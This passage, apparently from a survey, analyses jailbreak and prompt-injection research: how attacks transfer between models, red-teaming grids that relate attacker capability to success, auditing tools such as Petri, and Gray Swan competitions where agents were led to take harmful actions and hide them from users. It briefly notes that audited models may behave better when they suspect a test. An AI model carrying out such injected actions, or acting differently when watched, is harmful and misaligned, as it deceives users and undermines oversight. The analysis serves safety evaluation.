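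To measure a model's focus, Lin and colleagues had it complete a statement about a prompt's intent, removed words from the prompt one at a time, and recorded how much the completion changed. In their example, text that GCG had added using Llama 2 7B Chat accounted for 63% of the effect on that model but only 35% on Llama 2 13B Chat. With PAIR, which produces readable text, the share fell from 67% to 43%. These figures come from a single request. They also compared methods over a standard set of requests, and focus shifted least between models with a method they had designed to avoid the problem. But they added up the shifts over every word, which favours their method because it does not lengthen prompts.

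Lin and colleagues' transfer results fit poorly with the idea that prompts transfer best within a model family. GCG prompts made on Llama 2 7B Chat almost never worked on two other Llama models but nearly always worked on Vicuna 13B and a Mistral model. However, they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so the high success rates may include many harmless answers.

The Vicuna model and Llama 2 13B Chat started from the same pretrained model, but Llama 2 Chat then received far more safety training. Prompts can therefore appear to transfer well just because the target has weak defences. Success rate and AUROC can also lead to different conclusions, because a weak target raises the success rate for prompts from any source, while AUROC compares prompts only with others on the same target.

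*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) fits attacks even more closely to one model, by optimising numbers that go directly into the model's internal representation of its input, rather than text. In tests on eight language models, these attacks worked to varying degrees on the model they were optimised for but did not seem to work on others, even when the representations had the same number of dimensions. The later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, argues that such attacks transfer only when models' internal geometries are aligned, whereas attacks on a shared input such as text transfer readily. This agrees with Lin and colleagues that closely fitted attacks transfer poorly, and with Angell and colleagues that similar representations help transfer.

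### The same data, trained again

All these comparisons use models that differ in several ways at once. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) removed most of these differences in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with a public collection of 75 models with 1 billion parameters each, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. Runs on the same dataset differ only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data. The researchers gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, producing 150 models.

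Each model answered 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times. Chang and colleagues calculated how often it failed to refuse each prompt and correlated these rates between models, correcting for the noise from sampling only 20 answers. They also recorded how often a prompt that worked at least 90% of the time on one model did so on another. Finally, they compared attack templates, which are standard wordings that can go around any request. Where one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, they counted how often the order reversed on a second model.

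| What the two models share | Correlation between prompts' rates | Reliable prompts that stay reliable | Template leads that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Repeating the pretraining on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. Two models from the same run shared a best template in 67% of pairs, compared with just 27% for models from different runs on the same data. Reusing the seed hardly helped, because when the researchers repeated one run with its original seed, small differences in the computation still lowered the correlation to 0.844.

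These prompts came from public benchmarks and were not fitted to any of the 150 models, yet the models still differed in which prompts worked on them. The way attacks are made, which Lin and colleagues blame, therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Prompts from a search like ToxSearch could be even more model-specific, because the search selects them for one model.

Much also carries over between models that share neither run nor data, whose results have a correlation of 0.779. Part of this agreement arises because some templates are strong, and some requests easy, on nearly every model. Chang and colleagues could estimate and subtract these general effects for 1,212 of the prompts. The gap in correlation between same-run and different-run pairs then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Angell and colleagues' AUROC includes the general effects, so some of the transfer they measured may have little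 to do with how similar a particular pair of models is.

The judge in Chang and colleagues' study missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, which a human audit corrected to 28%. The main result is more reliable than these rates because it also appeared when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. But no model had more than 1 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

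The 150 models are public, so researchers could calculate the neighbour overlap between them and check whether it predicts transfer. The models share the same family, architecture and safety data, so this test would avoid the main weakness of the original correlation.

### Predictions for an unseen family

Suppose a search has found strong prompts on a Llama model, and an evaluator wants to know whether they also work on a model from a new developer. The evaluator should first measure how similar the two models are, on Angell and colleagues' account. If the similarity is high, the strongest prompts on Llama should also be among the most successful on the new model. But models from different families are usually less similar, and the account then predicts very little. Outsiders cannot measure similarity this way for a closed model, because they have no access to its internal representations.

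If Lin and colleagues are right, prompts will lose some of their effect on any new model, and meaningless strings will lose more than readable text. Their account is less helpful for predicting which models are most at risk. Chang and colleagues' results are a reason for caution even with a new model from the same developer, if it comes from a new pretraining run. For a new model family, the correlation could be lower than 0.779, since their models all had the same architecture and safety training.

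None of these accounts predicts how often the prompts will succeed on the new model. The contrast between Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat suggests that the success rate depends heavily on the new model's safety training. The accounts also cover only existing prompts, not what a new search might find or how its results would depend on the capability gap between the prompt generator and the target.

Researchers could use the existing data for a small test of Angell and colleagues' account on unseen model families. They could estimate the relationship between similarity and transfer from two of the three families, then predict the results for pairs that include the third. Repeating this for each family would give only three tests, so a convincing answer would need models from several more developers. Researchers should record their predictions before sending any adversarial prompts to those new models.

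## Experiments that cross many prompt generators with many targets

A grid experiment runs a new search for every pairing of several prompt generators with several target models, so researchers can compare different generators on one target or see how one generator performs on different targets. Transfer studies instead reuse existing prompts.

### A grid of over 600 pairings

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) crossed 22 generators with 29 targets to study how red teaming changes when targets become more capable than the models or people attacking them. The first version, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), covered more than 500 pairings, and the retitled revision of February 2026 covers more than 600.

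The generators pursued 50 harmful goals using four existing attack methods, which imitate human red-teamers' writing. They had up to 25 attempts at each goal, and a goal counted as a success if any attempt worked. The same neutral judge made the final decision for every pairing. For each pairing, Panfilov and colleagues used the result of the most successful method.

They also altered the generators to stop them from refusing to write attacks. Otherwise a capable model with strict safety training could do badly as a generator just because it refused, as Llama 3.1 8B may often have done in ToxSearch. Differences between the altered generators better reflect how well each one writes attacks. But the results describe altered models, so an evaluator who uses a generator as its developer released it may see lower success rates and a different ranking.

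More capable generators succeeded more often. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. They report a strong correlation between a generator's benchmark score and its success, above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another. Success also correlated with scores on the social-science questions, and the researchers recommend that developers measure how persuasive their models are.

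Success fell once the target was more capable than the generator. Four early Llama models were outliers that did not fit this pattern.

### The capability gap

To put generators and targets on one scale, Panfilov and colleagues convert benchmark scores to log-odds. If the generator answers a share g of the questions correctly and the target a share t, then

capability gap = ln(g / (1 − g)) − ln(t / (1 − t)).

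The gap is positive if the generator is more capable than the target and negative if it is less capable. For a target that scores 60%, the gap is about −1 with a generator that scores 36%, 0 with one that scores 60%, and about +1 with one that scores 80%.

Log-odds stretch the ends of the scale. A rise from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to a model's log-odds, while a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. The stretching makes sense if the last few questions are the hardest, but it also magnifies errors. If two models both score above 90%, a few mislabelled questions could noticeably change the log-odds gap between them.

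Panfilov and colleagues then fit a line for each target that relates the log-odds of success to the gap. The median line has a slope of 1.73 and a printed intercept of −0.79:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79,

where p is the share of goals on which the generator succeeds. With a gap of 0 the right-hand side is −0.79, so p = 1 / (1 + e^0.79), or about 31%. A gap of −1 gives 7% and a gap of +1 gives 72%.

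However, the minus sign in the printed intercept is doubtful. The appendix lists intercepts for individual targets, and 19 of the 23 non-outlier intercepts are positive, so their median must be positive too. Either the printed sign is wrong or the printed intercept and the appendix use different conventions. The table shows both possibilities.

| Capability gap | Success with intercept −0.79 | Success with intercept +0.79 |
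|---|---|---|
| −1 (target more capable) | 7% | 28% |
| 0 (equal) | 31% | 69% |
| +1 (generator more capable) | 72% | 93% |

Panfilov and colleagues describe a sharp drop in success once the target is more capable than the generator. That description fits the right-hand column better, where success falls by 41 percentage points between gaps of 0 and −1. In the middle column, most of the fall happens while the generator is still more capable than the target.

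Changing the generator has a large effect with either sign. Three evaluators using different generators could test the same target, with the same methods, goals and judge, and report success rates of 7%, 31% and 72% with one sign, or 28%, 69% and 93% with the other. Based on the slope alone, each additional unit of gap multiplies the odds of success by e^1.73, or about 5.6. So readers can learn little about how safe a target is from a success rate reported without the name of the generator.

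ToxSearch uses Llama 3.1 8B as both prompt generator and target, so the capability gap is zero. If the capability trend also applies to evolutionary searches for toxicity, a stronger generator would have elicited more toxicity from the same target.

### Capability or safety training

The evidence is clearer about generators than about targets, because different generators can be tested against the same target, with the same safety training. Changing the target changes capability and safety training together. Developers have improved both over the years, so a newer target might resist attacks because it is better at recognizing them or because its developer trained it harder to refuse.

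The way the fit works makes this problem easy to miss. For a single target, t is fixed, so the gap is just the generator's log-odds score minus a constant. If k is the slope and b the intercept, and we write G and T for the two log-odds scores, the line is

k(G − T) + b = kG + (b − kT).

A good fit for one target therefore shows only that success rises with G. Showing that the target's own capability matters requires comparing targets, because in a single target's fit b could offset any change in T. If the gap fully explained success, all 29 targets would have the same slope and intercept.

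A model's score on a benchmark of academic questions does not always predict how well it resists adversarial prompts, and the four Llama outliers are the clearest cases. The benchmark does not measure how firmly a developer has trained a model to refuse. A developer could give extra safety training to a weak model, or leave it out of a strong one, without changing the model's score much. Meta's Llama 2 Chat models, which had heavy safety training, also stood out in the transfer experiments by Lin and colleagues.

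Testing copies of one base model with different safety training could again separate the two explanations, because any generator would have nearly the same capability gap to each copy. A simpler check would be to estimate separate slopes for G and T in the existing grid. The gap formula assumes that a stronger generator raises success exactly as much as an equally stronger target lowers it, which may not fit the data.

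In the meantime, tracking safety over time with a fixed generator requires care. Suppose a developer replaces a model that scores 60% on the benchmark with one that scores 80%, and an evaluator attacks both with a generator that also scores 60%. The median line predicts that the attack success rate will fall from 31% to 7%, or from 69% to 28% with the other sign. The evaluator might attribute the fall to better safety training, but a generator that had improved as much as the target would bring the rate back to where it started.

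By the same reasoning, Panfilov and colleagues warn that attackers of fixed ability, including people, may become ineffective against future models. The reasoning also raises a concern for developers, because a deployed model does not change while the open models available to attackers keep improving.

### A prediction for closed models

A curve can fit the models it came from and still fail on others, so Panfilov and colleagues tested their curves on models they had left out of the fitting. These were closed models, which developers offer only as a service. The curve fitted to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models predicted the results better than the other curves.

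This is more demanding than most tests of generality in the field, because the curve had to predict actual success rates for unseen targets. But the other curves did worse, so an evaluator has to know which family a new model will resemble, and they can't work that out from the benchmark score. The choice of family can change the predicted success rate considerably. If two families' curves have the same slope but intercepts that differ by 1, and the first predicts 31% at a gap of 0, the second predicts 55%.

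Picking the best of several curves after seeing the results also tends to make its error look smaller than it would on the next set of models, since one curve will always come closest. The Qwen 2.5 curve may have done best because Alibaba's safety training resembles that of the closed models, or it may have done best by chance. Researchers could find out with little effort by committing to that curve now and publishing its predictions for the next few closed models before attacking them.

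### Twenty-five attempts and a change of judge

As Chouldechova and colleagues argue, the rule for combining attempts is part of what a success rate measures, so the capability trend could look quite different under another rule. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the 7%, 31% and 72% in the median fit would correspond to chances of about 0.3%, 1.5% and 5% per attempt. Real attempts don't meet this assumption, because some goals are much easier than others and some methods learn from earlier failures. Still, a study that allowed one attempt would probably have found low rates for all three generators, and would have needed many more goals to tell the weaker two apart.

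Panfilov and colleagues also tried different judges for ranking the prompts within a search. The choice of judge affected success on the top-ranked prompt but not success over 25 attempts. For example, if 3 of the 25 prompts for a goal work, a judge that ranks prompts at random would put a working one first 12% of the time, and a perfect judge would always do so. The goal counts as a success over 25 attempts in both cases, because the final judge checks all 25 prompts.

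The ranking judge could still have influenced the result over 25 attempts by steering the generator towards better or worse prompts. That result barely changed, so the generator's skill seems to matter more than the quality of the feedback it receives. This is useful for evaluators who can afford only one strong model.

The choice of final judge can still matter. *What Counts as Attack Success* (2026) compared eight evaluators on identical model outputs and found that the choice of evaluator and cutoff could change the success rate and, in one comparison, which of two models looked more robust. The final judge's false positives also accumulate over 25 attempts. If they were independent and occurred at a rate of 1% per attempt, they alone would produce a success rate of 22%.

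Taking the best of four methods for each pairing also raises the figures slightly. With 50 goals, the measured rate for a true success rate of 31% has a standard error of up to 6.5 percentage points. If all four methods were equally effective and their errors were independent, the best of the four would exceed the true rate by up to 7 points on average, and the best of two by up to 4. Panfilov and colleagues did not run every method on every pairing, so some pairings had more chances to produce a high figure. The effect is too small to create the capability trend, but it could distort comparisons between pairings with similar results.

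Choosing the best method also hides which method produced each result. If one method works best with weak generators and another with strong ones, the curve combines results from both. This is useful for estimating what a flexible attacker could achieve, but less helpful for deciding whether a particular search method, such as ToxSearch, would keep its advantage with a new generator.

### Small models that attack well

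The 22 generators come from only five families, so the evidence for the trend is weaker than it appears from the number of pairings. Models within a family differ mostly in size, so the results may show only that larger versions of the same model attack better, not that capability predicts success across developers.

*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the wider claim, using a smaller grid of eight generators and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Its case study concerns faithfulness rather than harm. Faithfulness usually means whether an answer sticks to the information the model was given. The percentages are consistent with 1,500 tests for each pairing of generator and model.

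| Prompt generator | Success on Llama 3.1 8B | Success on Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Command R | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 10.3% | 13.0% |

The larger Llama and Qwen models were better generators than the smaller ones on both targets. But the best generator by far was Phi-3.5 Mini, a Microsoft model with about 4 billion parameters. It beat both the larger Phi-3.5 MoE and Qwen 2 72B, which has nearly 20 times as many parameters. On the 70B target, Phi-3.5 Mini's 95% confidence interval runs from 11.4% to 14.8%, well above that of any other generator.

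The researchers suggest that architecture may matter more than the number of parameters. The grid can't show this, because the eight models also differ in training data, safety training and how well they follow instructions. The paper's statistical test has six degrees of freedom, which fits seven generators rather than the eight in the table, but the differences are far too large for this to matter.

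Changing the generator had a much larger effect here than changing the target. The average success rate across the eight generators was 5.5% on one target and 5.4% on the other, but on the 70B target the best generator succeeded nearly eight times as often as the worst.

The choice of generator could change which target looks safer. Six of the eight generators did worse against the larger target, the 70B model, and an evaluator using Llama 3.1 70B as the generator would have found it slightly more robust. With Phi-3.5 Mini as the generator, the larger target failed 2.7 percentage points more often than the smaller one. That difference is about 2.3 standard errors if the tests are independent, so it may be real, but it is also the most extreme of eight comparisons.

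The table happens to include the four combinations needed to test whether a model is unusually good or bad at attacking itself. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B each appear in both roles. With the formula for the effect of matching, the result is

½ (2.47 + 2.93 − 1.67 − 4.20) ≈ −0.2 percentage points,

with a standard error of about 0.4. On the log-odds scale the effect is practically zero. So these two models show no sign that using the same model as generator and target distorts the result, which is mildly reassuring for ToxSearch. Both models are Llamas, though, and a weakness or strength shared by the whole family would cancel out of this calculation. The Llama generators were among the least successful in the table, and without a target from another family we can't tell whether they attack badly in general or only attack other Llamas badly.

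### Targets that no generator breaks

Grids work best when the success rates are not close to 0% or 100%. At a gap of −2, the median line with the printed intercept predicts a success rate of 1.4%, or fewer than one goal in 50. At that rate, two weak generators could differ severalfold in skill and both score zero.

*ACEA* (2026), an arena in which attacking and defending systems develop against each other, shows this problem in a grid of defences and targets. On one permissive target, the attacker won 21 of 30 rounds against the weakest defence and 19 of 30 against the next weakest. On a different target model, the same attacker had a success rate of zero against the weakest defence, which made that defence look perfect.

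The researchers conclude that the target's own alignment determines whether an attack can succeed at all. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from one attacker scoring zero. If the zero also comes from 30 rounds, the true rate for this attacker could be as high as about 10%, and a stronger attacker might have won often. Their comparison does show that the target can matter more than the defence around it. They base it on two targets that faced the attacker in the same state, because another target faced it at a different stage of its development and they could not separate the effect of that target from the effect of the attacker's development.

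Floor effects like this will become more common if evaluators keep using old generators while targets improve. The targets in Panfilov and colleagues' grid date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested several attacker models on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and more capable attackers again tended to do better. The direction of the trend may therefore still hold for current models, but one target is not enough to determine whether the slope of 1.73 does.

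### Auditing tools with more than one auditor

The same question applies to the prompt generator in automated audits. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025. A researcher writes short instructions for a scenario, and a language model called the auditor acts as the prompt generator. It decides what the target sees, playing out the scenario over many turns and inventing users and tools as needed. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception, flattery or power-seeking.

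Petri made it easy to test many target models. Anthropic's pilot study tested 14 models across 111 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Testing many targets, as RainbowPlus also did with twelve, does not show whether the results depend on the model that wrote the prompts.

An auditor can influence the results through how realistic its scenarios are, as well as how skilled it is at applying pressure. Some targets notice that a scenario is artificial, and they may behave better if they suspect a test. For this reason, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic. It also added 70 new scenarios. An auditor that writes unconvincing scenarios could therefore make a target look safer than it is, and the size of this effect might depend on how good the target is at noticing.

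According to the online summary *Petri*, Anthropic audited Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, on 362 scenarios, using its own Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as auditors. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each transcript, and the final figures are averages over all investigations and all three scorers.

Averaging scores from two auditors is clearly better than using one, because the result depends less on either auditor. But we can't tell from the average whether the auditors agreed. Suppose one auditor gives models X and Y scores of 2 and 4, while the other gives them 4 and 2. Both models average 3 and look equally safe, although each auditor found a large difference between them. The averages would be the same if both auditors had given both models a 3, but we could trust them much more.

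Separate figures for each combination of auditor and scorer would reveal such disagreements. Two auditors and three scorers give six figures per target on each measure, all calculated from transcripts and scores that the audit already produces. These figures would also show whether GPT-5.4, which was both an auditor and a scorer, scored transcripts from its own audits differently from transcripts of Claude Sonnet 4.6's audits.

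Anthropic took a more qualitative approach in a set of case studies from 2026. Where possible, it published "nearby" cases next to the main one, showing the behaviour under slightly different auditor configurations or scenario descriptions, and gave rough estimates of how often the behaviour occurred. Comparing these cases can reveal that a finding depends on a detail of the setup. But changing the configuration slightly is a weaker test than changing the auditor model, because the same model may keep the same tendencies and blind spots in every configuration.

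Outside researchers can run the stronger test, with a second auditor, using *Inspect Petri*, a version of Petri that Meridian Labs built with the red team of the UK AI Security Institute. It includes more than 170 scenario instructions and gives the auditor, target and judge separate roles. Repeating an audit with a second auditor would roughly double its cost. For ranking several targets, that money would probably be better spent on a second auditor than on twice as many scenarios with the first.

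## Human attacks tried on many deployed models

In public red-teaming competitions, people replace the prompt generator and attack the same set of commercial models for prize money. Gray Swan, a security company, runs such competitions with government institutes and model developers. Two of these competitions have led to detailed papers.

The targets in both were agents, language models that can use tools, for example to send emails or run code. In a direct attack, the attacker talks to the agent. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads while working for someone else, such as a web page.

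### The two competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long competition in March and April 2025. Zou also led the 2023 paper that introduced GCG. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), written by Gray Swan with advice from Anthropic, Meta and others, covers a later three-week competition. In both competitions, participants chose among targets without knowing which models they were.

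| | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Target models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Kind of attack | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| Success rates of the models | 1.5% to 6.5% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Both papers report a success rate per attempt, which is the number of successful attacks on a model divided by the number of conversations with it. Most search studies instead report the share of goals with at least one success. In the 2025 competition, participants succeeded at least once in every scenario against all 22 models, a rate of 100% by that second measure. In the 2026 competition, they succeeded at least once in all 37 scored scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 13 against Claude Opus 4.5.

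Gray Swan (2025) published the rates per attempt for each model in the first competition. Seven models stayed anonymous at the request of their developers, with rates between 3.0% and 4.6%. These are the other fifteen:

| Model | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 110,089 | 1.47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 118,905 | 1.61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98,403 | 1.85% |
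| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2.41% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92,425 | 2.44% |
| o3 | 13,958 | 2.50% |
| o1 | 80,895 | 2.56% |
| GPT-4.5 | 94,850 | 2.58% |
| Command R | 103,121 | 3.72% |
| Grok 2 | 83,715 | 4.15% |
| o3-mini | 72,599 | 4.23% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 63,831 | 4.75% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57,382 | 5.89% |
| Pixtral Large | 65,599 | 6.23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 6.49% |

The 2026 competition defined success more strictly, requiring the agent to carry out a harmful action and also hide it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other conditions in about 53% of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 met the other conditions in 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action. Together with its overall attack success rate, this implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate was therefore about eight times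 that of Opus for harmful actions alone, compared with 17 times for attacks that met all the conditions.

### Unequal effort

In the 2025 competition, participants held between 98,000 and 119,000 conversations with each of the three most robust models, and between 57,000 and 76,000 with each of the three least robust. The prizes may explain the difference, because the main leaderboard counted a success on a given model and scenario only once per person. People therefore had a reason to keep trying until they succeeded and then move on. The top five participants tied at 924 of the 968 possible combinations of model and scenario, presumably the most they could get.

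If everyone stops at the first success, the hardest scenarios dominate a model's rate. Suppose that an attempt on scenario k succeeds with probability p_k. It then takes 1/p_k attempts on average to succeed, and the rate over K scenarios is about

K / (1/p_1 + … + 1/p_K).

Suppose model A fails 5% of the time in each of two scenarios, while model B fails 10% of the time in one and 1% in the other. A's overall rate is 5%. Participants need about 110 attempts to succeed once in each scenario on B, which gives a rate of 1.8% and makes B look much safer than A. If they had made equally many attempts in both scenarios, B's rate would have been 5.5%, slightly worse than A's.

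The same effect may explain a discrepancy in the paper. Zou, Lin and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7% across all attacks, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million conversations is about 3.5%. Both figures could be right if the first is an average over scenarios.

The imbalance in effort was reversed in 2026, when participants made 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5. Gray Swan argues that uneven effort did not produce the ranking, because between 130 and 160 people attacked each model and the order stayed largely stable throughout. The number of people is weak evidence because the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, but the stable order is better evidence. Uneven effort is unlikely to explain a 17-fold difference between two models, but it could easily explain the difference between 1.0% and 1.3%.

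Participants also apply what they learn from attacking one model to the next. In the 2026 data, successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants discovered templates that worked on many models. A model added late therefore faces participants who already know which attacks work. Zou, Lin and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the rate for o3. Other companies' models in the table faced this problem to a lesser extent.

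Prizes give people a reason to exploit the judge as well as the model. Zou, Lin and colleagues found submissions that technically met the success criteria but not their intent. Participants in that competition could appeal when the automated judges rejected an attack, but they had no reason to appeal when the judges wrongly accepted one, so the remaining errors would tend to raise the attack success rates.

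Even with perfect judging, an attack success rate depends on which attacks it covers. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in 100 would almost certainly succeed, so some cases must be much harder than others.

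### Transfer between developers' models

After each competition, the organisers replayed successful attacks on other models. Zou, Lin and colleagues used a stricter judge to select up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 4,700 in all, and tried them on 19 models. For attacks that took several turns, they kept the earlier conversation, including the original model's replies, and had the new model write only the final response. This may have made an attack more or less likely to work than starting the conversation afresh.

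With one attack per scenario, the models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models failed in nearly all scenarios, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. Attacks often transferred between models from the same developer, and those that worked on robust models generally also worked on weaker ones. In a talk summarised in *Current State of AI Agent Security* (2025), Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models.

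For the 2026 paper, Gray Swan replayed 2,679 successful attacks once on each of the 13 original models and two new ones. Models that can't process images received 2,449 of these attacks.

| Target model | Success rate in the competition | Success rate in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not included | 16% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 4.8% | 30% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning | Not included | 35% |
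| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Nova 1 Premier | – | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | – | 53% |

The replay rates are higher because every attack had already succeeded against at least one model, and some were replayed on the same model they had originally worked on. For Opus, 2.5% is about 67 successes. The set included 44 attacks that had originally worked on Opus, and at least half of them worked again. Without those 44 attacks, its rate would be at most about 1.7%.

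Those 44 attacks succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, so attacks can transfer between models from different developers. These rates are close to the best one could expect, because even replaying an attack on its original model often fails. In the other direction, none of the attacks from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% worked on the more vulnerable models.

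Gray Swan suggests that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. Selection is a simpler explanation. If attacks differ mainly in strength and models mainly in resistance, an attack that breaks a robust model will probably break a less robust one, but success on the less robust model is little evidence of success on the robust one. We would then see the same one-way pattern without any difference in the kind of weakness.

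The source of an attack is also uncertain. An attack counts as coming from the model it succeeded on, but a participant may have developed it on an easier model and then tried it on Opus. In that case, its success on the easier model in the replay isn't new evidence of transfer. The source of the machine-made prompts in the ToxSearch replay is clearer, because the search used only one target.

Still, the best human attacks can be general. Gray Swan found a template that, with minor changes in wording, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 versions came from one person. By contrast, Gray Swan published 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL because none of them worked on any closed model.

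### More capable models and robustness

If the capability trend in Panfilov and colleagues' grid holds here, the same group of attackers should do worse against more capable targets. The competitions give this only weak support. Gray Swan compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31 across the 13 models (p = 0.3). Zou, Lin and colleagues also saw a negative correlation, but considered it inconsistent. GPT-4.5 is much larger than GPT-4o and scored better on capability benchmarks, yet attacks on it succeeded slightly more often (2.58% against 2.41%).

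A weak correlation across 13 models does not rule out a strong relationship, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29. A correlation of −0.31 would need nearly 40 models to reach the usual significance threshold. Most competition targets were also leading models of their time, and a narrower range of capability tends to weaken a correlation. The competitions and the grid therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest.

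Gray Swan's main counterexample is also weaker than it looks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. However, Kimi could not be tested on the scenarios where an agent operates a computer through its screen, and Gemini did worst on those, at 16.2%. The difference would have been smaller on the scenarios they shared.

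Part of the remaining disagreement could come from using people as attackers. Panfilov and colleagues could measure how capable their prompt generators were, but nobody has measured the participants on the same scale, so we can't calculate the capability gap. People may also rely on skills that a benchmark of academic questions doesn't measure, and they can reuse a template that they or somebody else found earlier, which doesn't require knowing more science than the target.

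Using agents could matter too. In 2026, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a task and hid it, so a less capable agent might have resisted by making mistakes. Greater capability would then help the attacker as well as the defence. But the Claude results suggest otherwise. Among attempts where the model took the harmful action, the share that also met the other conditions for success fell from 42% for Haiku 4.5 to 37% for Sonnet 4.5 and 24% for Opus 4.5.

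Differences in safety training are the best explanation for the data. Claude models were among the most robust in both competitions, and even the small Claude 3.5 Haiku did about as well as GPT-4o. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) of Gray Swan concludes that the training recipe matters more than the benchmark score. Within a family, the more capable model was often more robust, as with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, or Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5 Pro. This matches the capability trend, but here too safety training may have improved along with capability.

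Even within a model family, the ranking by robustness can depend on the test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures on a Gray Swan benchmark, where the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model. The other GPT-5.6 variants were less robust than Sol on that benchmark. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, the attacks succeeded most often against Sol, at 3.77%, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

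### Later rounds and standard tests

The models in the two papers are no longer current. Gray Swan has kept running the indirect injection competition, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. New rounds keep the evidence up to date, but the models, scenarios and participants can all change from one round to the next. A lower attack success rate in a later round could therefore be due to safer models, harder scenarios or less skilled attackers.

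Government institutes have so far mostly worked with these competitions rather than publishing comparable rankings of their own. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyze the 2026 data. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that more capable models were not always more robust, and that attacks transferred mainly from robust models to less robust ones. It cites a separate evaluation in which DeepSeek models were more vulnerable to such attacks than leading US models.

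MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, takes a different approach in its jailbreak benchmark. As *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* explains, it first measures a system's safety on ordinary prompts and then applies the same set of attacks to every system. For text models, the first step uses 1,200 public prompts in twelve risk categories. MLCommons calls the difference the resilience gap:

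resilience gap = share of safe answers without attacks − share of safe answers under attack.

This removes the problem of unequal effort and provides the baseline that the ToxSearch replay lacked. But the gap alone can mislead. A system that falls from 99% to 90% has a larger gap than one that falls from 80% to 75%, but the first is still safer under attack.

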